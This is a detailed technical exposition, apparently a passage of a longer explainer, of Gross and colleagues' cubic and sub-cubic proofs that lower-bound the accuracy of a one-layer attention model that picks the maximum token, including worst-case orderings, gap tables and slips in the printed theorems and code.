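The worse third token is x if this expression is positive and z if it is negative. Gross and colleagues derive this comparison in Lemma 9. In the example, the three terms are about 5.6, 5.5 and −0.3, so x is worse by a wide margin.

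Their Theorem 7, which states the overall result, has an additional factor of exp(a_x + a_z) in the last term. This must be a slip. Adding the same constant to every attention score leaves the attention weights unchanged, so it cannot change which token is worse. In the derived expression, this multiplies all three terms by the same factor, but in the printed version the last term grows faster than the other two. If every score in the example were higher by 5, the printed formula would give z as the worse token, although no weight had changed. The slip does not affect the certified accuracies, because the program checks every possible r and never uses the comparison.

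The first two terms of the comparison sum to T times the difference between h_x (v_x − S/T) and h_z (v_z − S/T). They favor tokens that combine a high token factor with a value far above the baseline. The last term favors the token with the higher value, regardless of its token factor, and grows with F, the total position factor of the free positions. When there are many free positions, the third tokens receive most of the attention, so how much each copy draws matters less.

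In the example, z overtakes x once there are 75 free positions alongside the two copies of m. By then s is above 10 for both tokens, and the check would normally fail whichever was worse. Still, the ranking of third tokens can change with c, with q, which sets the token scores, and with m and y, which set the values. Gibson and colleagues summarise the idea as sorting the other tokens by a combined score once the largest token and the query token are known. If the network is right with one token in all the free positions, it is also right when lower-ranked tokens replace some or all of its copies.

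### Pure sequences as corners

The averaging argument has a geometric counterpart. Set the position scores to zero for the moment, and let n_t be the number of free positions that hold token t. Then

s = (S + Σ_t n_t v_t h_t) / (T + Σ_t n_t h_t)

Apart from the constants S and T, the numerator and denominator are linear in the counts n_t. The counts are nonnegative and add up to c, so the allowed combinations form a line segment when there are two possible third tokens, a triangle when there are three, and a tetrahedron when there are four. The corners of these shapes are the pure sequences, in which one count equals c and the rest are zero.

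Now choose any threshold τ. Since the denominator is positive, s is at most τ exactly when

S − τT + Σ_t n_t h_t (v_t − τ) ≤ 0

The left side is linear in the counts, and a linear function on a segment, triangle or tetrahedron is largest at a corner. The corners are the pure sequences, so if the inequality holds for each of them, it holds for every mixture. If τ is the largest contribution among the pure sequences, no mixture can exceed it.

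Position scores change this argument only slightly. For each token t, we add up the position factors of the positions that hold t instead of counting those positions. These sums cannot be negative and have the fixed total F, so they lie in the same kind of shape, with the same corners. Each order of tokens corresponds to one point in the shape.

The picture also covers all the wrong answers together. Each wrong answer has its own threshold, which cuts off part of the shape along a flat boundary. The network is right in the region that remains. Any region left by flat cuts like these is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Gibson and colleagues describe the proof in these terms in the comments to their code. If all the corners of the shape lie in the region, so does the rest of the shape.

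The proof requires that the value of s between two points never exceeds the higher of the values at those points. Gross and colleagues call this property the convexity of softmax, though they say the word is only descriptive. It is weaker than textbook convexity, which would require the value halfway between two points to be no higher than the average of the values at those points. The function s fails that requirement in the example, where the two pure sequences average −6.9 and the mixture halfway between them has −6.7.

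The worst case in Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi's softmax bound also occurs at corners, but these corners may combine scores that no real input produces together. In the token argument, every corner is an actual sequence of tokens, so this step does not introduce impossible worst cases.

The saving grows quickly with sequence length. When m = 31 and q = 30, setting k = 4 and c = 2 gives 31 pure choices and 496 ways to choose two third tokens, ignoring order. With k = 20 and c = 18, there are still 31 pure choices, but about 7.3 trillion ways to choose the 18 third tokens.

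### The worst order

So far every m has stayed in place, but the r's and m's in a pure sequence with c copies of r can appear in different orders across the first k − 1 positions. Gross and colleagues count (k − 1)! permutations for each choice of tokens, but many of these give the same sequence because the tokens repeat. For k = 4 there are six permutations, which give three different sequences when c is 1 or 2. For k = 20 there are about 1.2 × 10^17 permutations, but at most 92,378 different sequences for a single choice of m, q, c and r.

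Order affects s only through the position factors, so consider what happens when two tokens trade places. Suppose x is at position i and z is at position j. Swapping them lowers the numerator of s by (p_i − p_j)(v_x h_x − v_z h_z) and the denominator by (p_i − p_j)(h_x − h_z). (If these amounts are negative, the sums rise.) A little algebra then gives

change in s = (p_i − p_j) × [h_z (v_z − s) − h_x (v_x − s)] / new denominator

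where s inside the brackets is the contribution before the swap. Call h_t (v_t − s) the leverage of token t. The formula says that a swap raises s when it moves the token with the higher leverage to the position with the higher position score.

Gross and colleagues state this as Lemma 3, in two cases. If x and z have the same token score, the swap does not change how much attention the other tokens get. Only the values of x and z matter, and the network does worse when the token with the higher value moves to the favored position. If the token scores differ, the swap also changes the denominator and with it the weights on all the other tokens. This change can outweigh the direct effect of the swap, which is why s appears in the formula.

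Suppose that when the positions before the last one are ranked by position score, the worst possible order has a z between two x's. If z has more leverage than x, swapping the z with the x above it raises s. If z has less leverage, swapping it with the x below raises s, because that x moves up. In both cases the new order is worse, which contradicts the assumption.

In the remaining case, x and z have equal leverage. Swapping them doesn't change s, so the program can move equal tokens together. Swapping tokens between positions with equal scores doesn't change s either. There is therefore always a worst order in which equal tokens occupy neighboring places in the ranking, which is Theorem 4. These places need not be next to each other in the sequence. For example, the second and fourth positions are neighbors in the ranking if they have the two lowest scores.

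A pure sequence has only m and r to arrange, so just two orders remain. The copies of r occupy either the c positions with the highest scores or the c positions with the lowest. For each query token, the program sorts the position scores once and tries the sorted list in both directions.

The earlier example, with two copies of m, two of x and m in the last position, illustrates the size of the effect. The first three positions now get the scores 0.31, 0 and −0.31, in line with the average size in the trained networks, and the last position gets 0. The contribution s is −6.0 when the other m is in the highest-scoring position, −4.7 when it is in the middle one and −3.6 when it is in the lowest. The last of these is the worst order for the network, with s about 1.3 higher than the −4.9 it was without position effects.

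In this example, the worst order puts the third token in the favored positions. This always happens when q = m and r has the higher value, because s then lies between the values of m and r, so r has positive leverage and m has negative leverage.

A different query token can reverse which order is worse for the network. Suppose a sequence has three tokens, one m, one r and the query token q, where q has score 0 and an extremely helpful value of −40. As before, m has score 0 and value −10, while r has score −1.2 and value 0. The first two positions have scores 0.31 and −0.31, and the last has 0. Putting r in the favored position gives −22.1, and putting m there gives −20.8, which is worse for the network. Because m has a higher score than r, favoring m takes more attention away from q, which helps even more than m does. A trained network is unlikely to have such values, but the theorem has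 to hold for any weights, so the program tries both orders.

### Bounding the position values separately

The logit difference also contains the position values, so a complete check has to include them. Each position then contributes v_t + w_i instead of v_t alone, and neither of the two steps still works.

For the mixing step, let the two free positions in the example without position scores have position values of 20 and −20, and let the positions that hold m have 0. With two copies of the same third token, the effects cancel, so the pure sequences still have −4.9 and −8.9. If x is instead in the position with value 20 and z is in the one with −20, the harmful position value counts for more than the helpful one, because x draws far more attention than z. The result is −4.3, which is worse than both pure sequences.

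The ordering step fails because a token that draws little attention may do the most damage in a position with a helpful value, where it stops the network from benefiting from that value. Ranking the positions by their scores is therefore not enough. Take three copies of m, one of them at the end, and a single x, with the same position scores of 0.31, 0, −0.31 and 0. Give the middle-ranked of the first three positions a position value of −10 and all the others 0. The total is −10.3 with x in the highest-ranked position, −11.4 with x in the lowest and −8.9 with x in the middle. The worst order, which has the highest total, puts x between two copies of m in the ranking. Theorem 4 rules out this order when there are no position values. Gross and colleagues note that their proof fails here because the worst case can involve a trade-off between token values and position values.

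They therefore bound the position values on their own, by the worst-case replacement described earlier. Theorem 6 states the bound in both directions, whatever the tokens and their order:

min w ≤ Σ_i A_i w_i ≤ max w

The program finds the worst s without the position values and then adds the largest position value. Gross and colleagues call the result a relaxed sequence, which is an ordinary sequence plus one position that receives all the attention, but only for the position values. The position scores b_i stay in the calculation of s, so the program still accounts exactly for how position affects the attention on each token.

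The resulting bound is somewhat loose. In the last example, the worst s over all orders is −7.1 and the largest position value is 0, so the bound is −7.1. The true worst case is −8.9, a gap of 1.8. For a given wrong answer and choice of tokens, the gap is at most the difference between the largest and smallest position values, which is 10 here. The examples use exaggerated numbers to make the failures visible. If the position values ran from −0.5 to 0.5, the gap would be at most 1.

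The position values are small in the trained networks. In the network that Gross and colleagues examined most closely, they matter less than even the direct term. A tighter version of Theorem 6 could use the fact that some positions hold known tokens and can receive only limited attention, but Gross and colleagues leave this out because it would gain little.

The pieces now fit together. Let R be a set of third tokens, all smaller than m. For every sequence in the group (m, q, c) whose third tokens all belong to R,

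logit difference ≤ max s_r + max w_i + direct term

where the first maximum runs over every r in R and both orders. To see why, start from any such sequence. Keep each m in place and replace all the third tokens by whichever of them gives the largest s_r. Then move the tokens of this pure sequence into its worst order. Neither step lowers s. The last two terms cover the position values and the direct term.

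The inequality holds for each wrong answer separately, and different wrong answers may have different worst tokens. If the right-hand side is negative for every wrong answer, the network answers correctly on all these sequences. The program can therefore test each r on its own, put those that pass into R, and count every mixture of them.

The test is sufficient but not necessary. If the direct term is 5 in the example without position effects, the sequence with two copies of x has a logit difference of about 0.1, so the network gets it wrong and x fails the test. The mixture of x and z has a logit difference of about −1.7, and the network may well answer it correctly. The proof still leaves the mixture out because x is not in R.

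### What the argument assumes

The proof needs no facts about what the network learned in training, but it relies on several features of the architecture.

Because the network has only one head, all the positions share a single softmax. This makes s a single fraction, and the averaging step applies to its numerator and denominator. With two heads, s would be a sum of two such fractions, and a mixture could be worse than every pure sequence.

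The attention score is the sum of a token part and a position part, so exp(a_t + b_i) is a product, and a token's factor h_t is the same in every position. If some tokens received extra attention in particular positions, the worst token could differ from one free position to the next, and the worst sequence might contain several third tokens. Layer normalisation, which Gross and colleagues left out, would prevent the score from splitting into these two parts, because it rescales the sum of the token vector and the position vector by an amount that depends on both.

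The query token q stays the same throughout a comparison because a different q could change all of the factors h_t and p_i together. For the same reason, the reordering step never moves the last token. Its attention weight and value enter through S and T, like those of the m's.

Once m and the wrong answer are given, the direct term depends only on the query token, so it is constant across the group. It can determine whether a check succeeds, but it doesn't affect which sequence is the worst. If the direct term also depended on the third tokens, the comparison between them would have to include it.

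Similarly, the token value v_t must not depend on which other tokens are present. This holds automatically in a one-layer network without perceptrons, because the head copies from each position before any information has moved between positions. The values measure the push towards y relative to the right answer m, so sequences are grouped by m to keep the right answer the same within each comparison.

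The proof never uses the fact that m is the largest token. It would work just as well if m were the smallest token or one with a special mark, as long as all sequences in a group had the same right answer in the same positions. Gross and colleagues therefore expect their convexity theorems to apply to other tasks in which a network has to retrieve one element of a sequence.

Most of these theorems bound s from below as well as from above. The same averaging shows that a mixture's s can't be lower than the lowest s among its pure sequences, and Theorem 6 bounds the position values on both sides. If the lower bound on the logit difference is positive for some wrong answer, the network must fail on every sequence that the bound covers. Gross and colleagues use only the upper bounds on s, which give lower bounds on accuracy, but they expect upper bounds on accuracy to be straightforward to prove.

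## Cases indexed by the largest, query and third token

The bound on mixtures lets us count right answers group by group, without listing the sequences in each group. Gross and colleagues built their cubic proof on this bound. The proof is called cubic because the number of combinations of m, q and r grows with the cube of the vocabulary size N.

### The program

The program keeps a running count of the sequences that the network is certain to get right. It goes through every largest token m from 0 to N − 1, every query token q from 0 to m, and every c that the pair allows, up to k − 1 if q = m and up to k − 2 if q is smaller. What it does with a group (m, q, c) depends on c:

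- If c = 0, every position before the last holds m, so the group has only one sequence. The program checks it and adds 1 to the count if it passes.
- If c is at least 1, the program takes each third token r from 0 to m − 1 in turn and checks the pure sequence with c copies of r. If n of these tokens pass, it adds C(k − 1, c) × n^c to the count.

Each check computes an upper bound on the logit difference that holds for every wrong answer and every order of the tokens before the last. The sequence passes if this bound is below zero. After the last group, the program divides the count by N^k.

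In a single formula,

certified accuracy = (1 / N^k) × Σ C(k − 1, c) × n^c

where the sum runs over all groups, and n is different for each. For c = 0, Gross and colleagues set n to 1 or 0 and read 0^0 as 0, so that a failed check adds nothing. Their Theorem 11 is the statement that this number never exceeds the true accuracy, whatever the network's weights.

The term C(k − 1, c) × n^c counts the sequences in the group whose third tokens all passed. It is the formula for the group's size with n in place of m. Most of these sequences are mixtures that the program never evaluates, but a mixture's logit difference can't exceed the largest bound among its third tokens, and all of those bounds are negative.

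No sequence enters the count twice, since its tokens fix m, q and c. To confirm that the groups also leave nothing out, suppose that every check passes, so that n = m whenever c is at least 1. By the binomial theorem, the groups for one pair (m, q) then add up to

(m + 1)^(k − 1) − m^(k − 1) if q < m

(m + 1)^(k − 1) if q = m

The first line lacks the term for c = k − 1, which is possible only when q = m. There are m query tokens below m and one equal to it, so the total for a given m is

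m × [(m + 1)^(k − 1) − m^(k − 1)] + (m + 1)^(k − 1) = (m + 1)^k − m^k

When we add these totals for m = 0 up to N − 1, each negative term cancels the positive term from the previous total, and only N^k remains. A network that passes every check therefore has a certified accuracy of exactly 100%.

A counting mistake can invalidate a proof as easily as a mistake about attention can. In an early version of their pseudocode, Gross and colleagues summed the terms for all counts from 0 to c instead of using only the term for c. With m = 31, q = 30 and k = 4, that formula would give a perfect network 3,072 correct answers on 2,977 sequences. The revised paper uses only the term for c.

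Gibson and colleagues guard against this in the PyTorch code on their slides, which stops if it ever counts more sequences than a group contains. As printed, the code departs from the paper's algorithm in two other places. It counts the sequence with c = 0 as correct without running its check. For N = 64, this affects at most 2,080 sequences, about 0.01% of the inputs when k = 4. More seriously, the code stores the query token's attention weight where the third token's weight should go, and if q = m it stores zero there, so the third tokens have no effect on the check. Theorem 11 covers the paper's algorithm, which has neither fault, so it gives no guarantee for the printed code.

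In a blog post introducing the work, the third label is the largest token other than m, but the paper's algorithm tests every possible third token. For the sequence 12, 31, 20, 30, it requires both 12 and 20 to pass and gives 20 no special role for being larger. The blog post's description fits the trained networks fairly well, since the largest of the other tokens will often be the most dangerous one, but the theorem has to hold for any weights.

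### What one failed check costs

When k = 4, m = 10, q = 3 and c = 2, one of the first three positions holds 10 and the other two hold smaller tokens, as in 7, 10, 2, 3. The group has 3 × 10² = 300 sequences. If nine of the ten third tokens pass, the program certifies 3 × 9² = 243 of the sequences, so one failed check leaves 19% of the group uncertified.

Suppose the failing token is 9. Of the 57 sequences that don't count, three have a 9 in both free positions, and the other 54 have one 9 and one smaller third token. The check failed for two 9s, which shows little about a single 9, because a single 9 draws less attention away from the 10. With the average figures for the trained networks, the logit difference against the wrong answer 9 is about −6 for the sequence 9, 10, 9, 3 and about −12 for 9, 10, 5, 3. The network could easily be right on all 57, but the program records only whether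 a token passed, not how many copies of it a sequence could contain without the check failing.

A third token that fails for one value of c can pass for another. With c = 1, there are two 10s and one third token before the last position. If token 9 and all the others pass there, all 30 sequences in that group count. The single sequence with c = 0 also counts if it passes. In that case, 1 + 30 + 243 = 274 of the 331 sequences for the pair (10, 3) count.

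In general, the program certifies a share (n/m)^c of each group with c at least 1. Because of the exponent, a failure reduces this share much more in long sequences. With k = 20 and c = 18, the same single failure among ten third tokens leaves 0.9^18, or about 15%, of the group certified.

| Largest token and number of third tokens | One failing token | Two failing tokens | Three failing tokens |
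|---|---|---|---|
| m = 10, c = 2 | 81% | 64% | 49% |
| m = 10, c = 18 | 15% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| m = 60, c = 2 | 97% | 93% | 90% |
| m = 60, c = 18 | 74% | 54% | 40% |

A sequence with eighteen third tokens will probably contain the failing token, but seldom many copies of it. In the group with m = 10 and c = 18, more than two thirds of the uncounted sequences contain it only once or twice, while the failed check used eighteen copies. So the longer the sequence, the less the worst case resembles the inputs that the proof leaves uncounted because of it.

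The rows for m = 10 matter little for the total when k = 20, since hardly any sequences of twenty random tokens have a maximum of 10 or less. The largest of twenty tokens averages about 60, and in a group with that maximum, a single failing third token leaves about a quarter of the sequences uncertified. Gross and colleagues report certified accuracies for k = 20 that average about 88%, which requires at least roughly half of all sequences to be in groups where no third token fails.

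### Tables and running time

Theorem 12 gives a running time of O(N³k²). There are about kN³/3 checks, and each one computes a softmax over k positions in two different orders, which takes O(k) operations as long as the check doesn't repeat the network's matrix arithmetic.

The program does that arithmetic once, at the start, and stores the results in five tables:

| Table | Number of entries |
|---|---|
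| Token score of every token, for every query token | N² |
| Position score of every position, for every query token | Nk |
| Contribution of every attended token to every logit | N² |
| Contribution of every position to every logit | Nk |
| Direct term of every query token for every logit | N² |

With N = 64, the three larger tables have 4,096 entries each. Gross and colleagues assume d and k are smaller than N, so filling the tables takes at most on the order of N³ operations.

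Each check then needs only a few lookups and the two softmaxes. It reads the scores of m, r and q, adds the sorted position scores, and computes the attention weights, which reduce to three totals, one for each of these tokens. Running the network on one sequence takes on the order of Nkd operations, by Gross and colleagues' count for brute force. The cubic proof therefore saves work both by checking far fewer sequences and by doing much less computation on each.

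Gibson and colleagues split the program into two stages. The first computes the three attention totals for every q, m, r and c in both orders, and the second combines them with the values. The table of totals has 6N³k entries, or about 6.3 million for N = 64 and k = 4. Many are empty because q and r cannot exceed m.

Increasing k from 4 to 20 multiplies N³k² by only 25, and one factor of k can be removed. Since exp(a_t + b_i) equals exp(a_t)exp(b_i), a program could add up the position factors along each sorted list once per query token and reuse the sums for every m and r. Each check would then take the same time at any length, and the total would grow as N³k.

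The vocabulary size N is a harder limit, because doubling it multiplies the work by eight. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, which is modest for a language model, N³ is more than 10^14, so a proof at that scale would have to avoid checking every combination of three tokens.

### Taking the maximum over wrong answers early

A check has to rule out every wrong answer y. If the program tested the N − 1 wrong answers one at a time in every check, the work would grow with N⁴. Gross and colleagues avoid this by taking the maximum over wrong answers separately for each part of the logit difference, before putting the parts together. For each token t and each m, the program computes

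V_t = max over y of (v_t + max w_i)

where v_t and the position values w_i both depend on y and m. For each pair (m, q), it also computes D, the largest direct term over all wrong answers. The bound for a pure sequence with c at least 1 is then

D + max over both orders of (A_m V_m + A_r V_r + A_q V_q)

where A_m, A_r and A_q are the total attention weights on the three tokens. If q = m, the weight on the last position belongs to A_m and the final term disappears. There are at most N² values of V_t and N² values of D, and each takes the maximum of N − 1 numbers, so this preparation stays within N³ operations.

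The result is still a valid bound because, for any y, the true token and position values add up to at most V_t, and raising the values never lowers their weighted average. The earlier arguments about mixtures and orders work for any set of token values, so they apply to V_t. They also become simpler, because all the wrong answers share one list of values and each group has a single worst third token.

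The position values go inside the maximum so that the token part and the position part use the same wrong answer. Adding the same amount to every token's value adds exactly that amount to the weighted average. Taking the largest position value over all wrong answers separately and adding it at the end, as the program does with the direct term, would have loosened the bound without saving any work.

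Some of this looseness remains because the program still takes a separate maximum for each of the three tokens. In the sequence 20, 31, 20, 30, for example, 31 gets about 77% of the attention and 30 gets about 23%. Suppose that when the head attends only to 31, the strongest competitor is 25, which trails 31 by 7, a cautious figure for the network that Gross and colleagues studied most closely. Suppose also that attending to 30 raises the logit for 30 by 21.7 relative to the logit for 31, and leaves 25 level with 31.

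| Wrong answer used | From attention to 31 | From attention to 30 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 throughout | −16.8 | 4.9 | −11.9 |
| 25 throughout | −5.4 | 0 | −5.4 |
| 25 for token 31, 30 for token 30 | −5.4 | 4.9 | −0.5 |

No single wrong answer comes closer than −5.4, but the program's bound is −0.5. The largest direct term is 2.5, so the sequence fails the check even though the network gets it right by a margin of nearly 3. The third token, 20, has almost no effect on this because it receives hardly any attention. Every other r also fails, so n = 0 and the program verifies none of the 2,883 sequences in the group (31, 30, 2).

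If V_m is −7 and the other tokens have V_t = 21.7, the weighted sum is negative, as the check requires, only when the tokens other than m receive less than about 24% of the attention in total. Including a largest direct term of 2.5 lowers this limit to about 16%. If the wrong answers are tested separately and the direct term is ignored, a single competing token could receive almost half of the attention before the network's margin over that token disappeared.

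In the group (10, 3, 2), two 9s receive about 37% of the attention, two 8s receive about 14%, and smaller tokens receive less. With the limit at 16%, the token 9 fails and the other nine tokens pass, which gives the 243 certified sequences of the worked example. By the estimates, however, the network is correct on all 300.

At N = 64 and k = 4, computing the exact maximum would take roughly 130 million additions and multiplications, which a laptop can do in seconds. The program takes the maximum early to keep the growth in computation cubic, and a comment in the code on the slides gives the compute budget as the reason. For c = 0 the program takes the exact maximum, combining all the parts for each y before comparing the wrong answers. Each pair (m, q) needs only one such check, so testing every y takes no more computation than the rest of the program.

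### Other input distributions

When some sequences are more likely than others, the program runs the same checks but weights each group by its probability instead of its size. If only part of a group passes, the program also needs the probability of that part.

In the simplest case, each token is drawn independently, with probability u_t for token t. If U is the sum of u_r over the third tokens that passed, the certified part of the group (m, q, c) has probability

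C(k − 1, c) × u_q × u_m^(k − 1 − c) × U^c

and the certified accuracy is the sum of these terms over all groups, leaving out any group with c = 0 whose check failed. With u_t = 1/N for every token, each term becomes C(k − 1, c) × n^c / N^k, as before.

The share certified within a group can depend heavily on how often each third token occurs. In the group (10, 3, 2), where only the third token 9 fails, the share is 81% if all ten third tokens are equally likely, but 25% if 9 occurs as often as the other nine combined.

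When only the total probability of each group is known, the program can multiply that probability by (n/m)^c if the sequences within the group are equally likely. Without this assumption, it can count a group's probability only if every check passed, because otherwise all of that probability might fall on sequences that contain a failing token.

This matters in practice when inputs are correlated. Suppose the tokens are four successive hourly temperatures, rounded to whole degrees. Neighboring readings tend to be close, so the second-highest is often one degree below the highest, and tokens just below m are the most likely to fail their checks. A high certified accuracy on uniformly random sequences would then be a poor guide to accuracy on temperatures. The program would need the probability that all the third tokens in a sequence pass, which may have no short formula for correlated inputs.

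If the distribution in use is uncertain, Gross and colleagues suggest proving the bound for a broad distribution that covers the likely ones. The uniform distribution partly serves this purpose. Suppose the certified accuracy is 95% and no sequence is more than twice as likely in use as under the uniform distribution. The uncounted sequences then have a total probability of at most 10%, so the network is right at least 90% of the time. If some sequences could be twenty times as likely, the 10% limit rises to 100%, and this argument no longer gives a useful bound.

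The counting step can also be changed to measure log-loss instead of accuracy, an option Gross and colleagues mention. Log-loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the right answer. If a check gives the bound B on the logit difference for every wrong answer, the log-loss is at most ln(1 + (N − 1)e^B). For a mixture, B is the highest bound among its third tokens. The program can sort the third tokens of a group by their bounds, from lowest to highest, and the j-th token is then the worst in C(k − 1, c) × (j^c − (j − 1)^c) sequences. In the group (10, 3, 2), the token 9 comes last and is the worst in 3 × (10² − 9²) = 57 sequences. These sequences count as errors under accuracy, but under log-loss each adds a finite amount that depends on how badly the check failed.

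## Cases indexed by the query and largest token alone

The factor of N³ in the cubic proof comes mainly from checking every third token r. In the trained networks, most third tokens receive so little attention that their identity hardly matters, so Gross and colleagues leave r out of the labels in their shorter proofs. They choose a gap g for each group (m, q, c) and count only the sequences in which every token other than m is at least g below m. A single check, with one worst-case value for all the other tokens, then covers every sequence that the gap allows.

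The number of checks falls to the number of (m, q, c) labels, which is on the order of N²k. For k = 4 that means 6,301 checks instead of 178,816.

### How quickly the danger falls off

To justify the gap, Gross and colleagues measured each token's potential harm in the network they examined most closely. They took the highest logit that the head contributes when it attends only to that token, and subtracted the lowest. Copying the token can't push any wrong answer ahead of the right one by more than this difference. The harm averaged about 43, while the right answer typically leads by at least 7 when the head attends only to the largest token. With equal attention, a single harmful token could therefore easily outweigh the largest one.

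But attention falls off steeply below m. In this network the score rises by about 1.22 from one token to the next, so a token one step below m gets about 30% of the weight that m gets, and a token three steps below gets less than 3%. This weighting reduces the harm of 43 to about 13 at distance 1, 1.1 at distance 3 and 0.3 at distance 4.

| Distance below m | Harm scaled by attention | Least weight on m | Estimated logit difference |
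|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 53% | 16.5 |
| 2 | 3.7 | 79% | 3.4 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 93% | −3.4 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 98% | −5.9 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 99% | −6.7 |

The last two columns are estimates for a sequence of four tokens with one m and three others, all at the given distance. Excluding the direct term and the position values, the logit difference is −7 times the weight on m plus 43 times the remaining weight. By this cautious estimate, the network could give a wrong answer at distances 1 and 2, but it has some margin from distance 3 onwards.

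The method counts the sequence 12, 31, 20, 30 as an error, although the network's estimated margin on it is about 12. The query token, 30, is one below the largest token, 31, so only a gap of 1 would include the sequence, and with that gap the check is far from passing.

Longer sequences need larger gaps if the scores stay the same. The combined harm from nineteen tokens at distance 3 could be about 21 relative to a single m, three times the margin of 7. At distance 5 it would be about 1.8. A network for twenty tokens would have to separate neighboring tokens more sharply to keep its gaps as small as a four-token network's.

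### Bounding attention and harm separately

To stay below N³, the program can't perform even one operation for every combination of three tokens. The wrong answer y counts as one of the three, because it also takes N values. Dropping r is therefore not enough. The cubic proof also looks for the worst wrong answer separately for every pair of m and an attended token, and again for every pair of m and q. The sub-cubic proof replaces these searches with cruder quantities:

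| Quantity | Cubic proof | Sub-cubic proof |
|---|---|---|
| Push from an attended token t other than m | Worst over y, separately for each m | Harm of t, the same for every m |
| Direct term | Worst over y, separately for each pair (m, q) | Highest minus lowest entry for q |
| Attention score of the other tokens | Each token's own score | Highest score of any allowed token |

The highest entry in a row minus the lowest is a valid bound on the gap between the entries for y and m, because no two entries in the row can be further apart. The bound is loose because it is computed as if m had the lowest entry in every row.

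For each group, the program combines five numbers. H is the greatest harm of any token that the gap allows. B is the largest logit difference over all wrong answers when the head attends only to m, typically −7 or lower. D is now the range of the direct term for q, and W is the largest position value over all positions and wrong answers. The fifth number, α, is the least total weight that the positions holding m can receive. The check succeeds if

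D + W + αB + (1 − α)H < 0

To find α, the program gives every other position the highest score a⁺ of any allowed token and puts the copies of m in the positions with the lowest position scores. Let P be the sum of the position factors where m stands and P′ the sum over the remaining positions. Then

α = exp(a_m) P / [exp(a_m) P + exp(a⁺) P′]

The last position can't move. It belongs to P if q = m and to P′ otherwise.

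Theorem 14 justifies this order. When a sequence contains only two kinds of tokens, the head's contribution is a weighted average of two values, and the order affects only their weights. The worst order puts the token with the higher value in the favored positions, whatever the attention scores are. The cubic proof has to try both orders because a separate query token can change which one is worse. Here the program treats the query token like any other token below m, unless q equals m.

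Theorem 15 lets the program pick the worst attention score and the worst value independently of each other. As printed, the theorem lowers the score of the better token, which would be sound but far too loose to be useful. Algorithm 6, which contains the check, raises the score of the worse token instead. Gross and colleagues only sketch the proof of Theorem 15, but the algorithm's bound is easy to verify directly.

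Take any sequence that the gap allows and any wrong answer, and let A be the actual weight on m. The positions that hold m contribute at most AB, and the others contribute at most (1 − A)H. Together they contribute at most

AB + (1 − A)H = H − A(H − B)

If B is less than H, AB + (1 − A)H rises as A falls. Since A is never below α, αB + (1 − α)H is at least as large as the true contribution. Adding D and W covers the rest of the logit difference. If B is at least H, the check fails anyway, because H, D and W are never negative.

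Only N sequences consist of one repeated token m, so the program checks each of them exactly against every wrong answer. As printed, Algorithm 7, a longer version of the program, reverses the choice between the least and the greatest weight on m. It would therefore use the weight most favorable to the network, which is unsound, so Algorithm 6 is the version to rely on.

### A worst case that matches no sequence

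In the sequence 12, 31, 20, 28, with a gap of 3, the allowed tokens run from 0 to 28. If scores rise with token size, the check gives all three positions other than the one holding 31 the score of token 28. It also gives them the harm of whichever allowed token has the most. If that is token 5, with a harm of 60, which is within the range that Gross and colleagues measured, the check describes a sequence with three copies of a nonexistent token that draws as much attention as 28 and does as much harm as 5.

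The harm of token 5, B and the direct term may also each concern a different wrong answer. The imagined sequence may not even contain the query token. That token still determines the attention scores, but the program has replaced the token's own score and value in the last position with worse ones.

With these figures, α is about 93% and the token part of the bound is about −2.2. In the real sequence, 31 gets about 97% of the weight and nearly all the rest goes to 28. If 28 has a typical harm of 43, the true contribution is at most about −5.7. Each replacement can only move the estimate against the network, so a negative bound for the imagined sequence guarantees a right answer on the real one. But if the direct term and position values added 3, the check would fail even though the network would still be right on the real sequence.

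The program could avoid this mismatch by ranking tokens by attention and harm together, as the cubic proof effectively does. But that ranking depends on the token, m and q, so computing it for every combination takes on the order of N³ operations. Gibson and colleagues give this as their reason for choosing the worst token independently. They also observe that tokens rank in largely the same order of harm for every m, which limits the loss from using one measure of harm throughout.

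Each group of sequences has a single check, and if it fails, no sequence in the group counts. A failure has a smaller effect in the cubic proof, where a failing third token removes only the mixtures that contain it.

### What the program computes

For each query token, the program goes through the tokens from 0 upwards and records the highest score so far, which takes N² steps in total. It records the greatest harm so far in a second list in the same way. Each check can then look up a⁺ and H without going through the allowed tokens again. This method doesn't require larger tokens to get higher scores. If a small token drew a lot of attention, its score would enter a⁺ for every larger m and lower the certified accuracy.

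According to Theorem 17, the running time is O(N²d + N²k²). The first term comes from multiplying out the network's tables, and the second from about N²k checks, each of which computes a softmax over k positions. Doubling the vocabulary size N multiplies the work by about four instead of eight. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, N² is only 2.5 billion. A low-rank approximation of the attention scores, which keeps only their main pattern and bounds the remainder, can reduce the work further without changing the cases.

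In *Guarantees-Driven Mechanistic Interpretability*, slides for an early talk on the project, Gross gives the number of sequences as 1,048,576 for the cubic proof and about 65,536 for the sub-cubic one. These figures equal N³k and N²k² for k = 4, so they are better read as a measure of how the work grows than as a count of labels. The sub-cubic proof certified only about 55% at that stage.

### The gap table

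The right gap varies between groups. When more positions hold tokens other than m, each of those positions must receive less attention. The gap must also be wider for any value of m that the network copies less reliably. Gross and colleagues therefore use a table with a separate gap for every combination of m, q and c.

They define the best gap as the smallest one for which the network answers every allowed sequence correctly. The straightforward way to find it takes longer than the brute-force proof, although they expect it to be easy to speed up. The slow search does not make the proof longer, because the proof only has to store the finished table and verify it.

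The table has on the order of N²k entries. For k = 4, the 6,301 groups need slightly fewer numbers than the network has weights. Trying every possible gap for every group instead would bring back the third factor of N.

By Theorem 16, the program returns a valid lower bound on accuracy for any gap table, even one filled with random numbers, so the bound's validity doesn't depend on the search that produced the table. If an entry is too small, the check fails and the group adds nothing. If an entry is larger than necessary, the check may still pass, but the program counts fewer sequences.

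For k = 4, someone who finds the gaps by running every input already knows the exact accuracy, so the short proof mainly benefits people who check the result later. For k = 20, running every input is infeasible, so any search for gaps needs a faster method.

To calculate H, the program uses the smallest gap the table lists for m and c under any query token, rather than the gap for q itself. This may admit more tokens than the group does, so H may be too high but never too low. Using the smallest gap also makes H independent of q, as the averaging method described below requires.

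### Counting what a gap keeps

Suppose m = q = 50, g = 3 and k = 4, and none of the first three positions holds 50, so c = 3. Each of these positions could hold any of the 50 smaller tokens without a gap, but the gap limits each to the 48 tokens from 0 to 47. If the check passes, the program can count 48³ = 110,592 of the group's 125,000 sequences, or about 88%.

With k = 20 and c = 19, the same gap keeps only (48/50)^19 of the group, or about 46%, because nineteen tokens are much more likely than three to include a 48 or a 49. A gap of 5 would keep about 21%.

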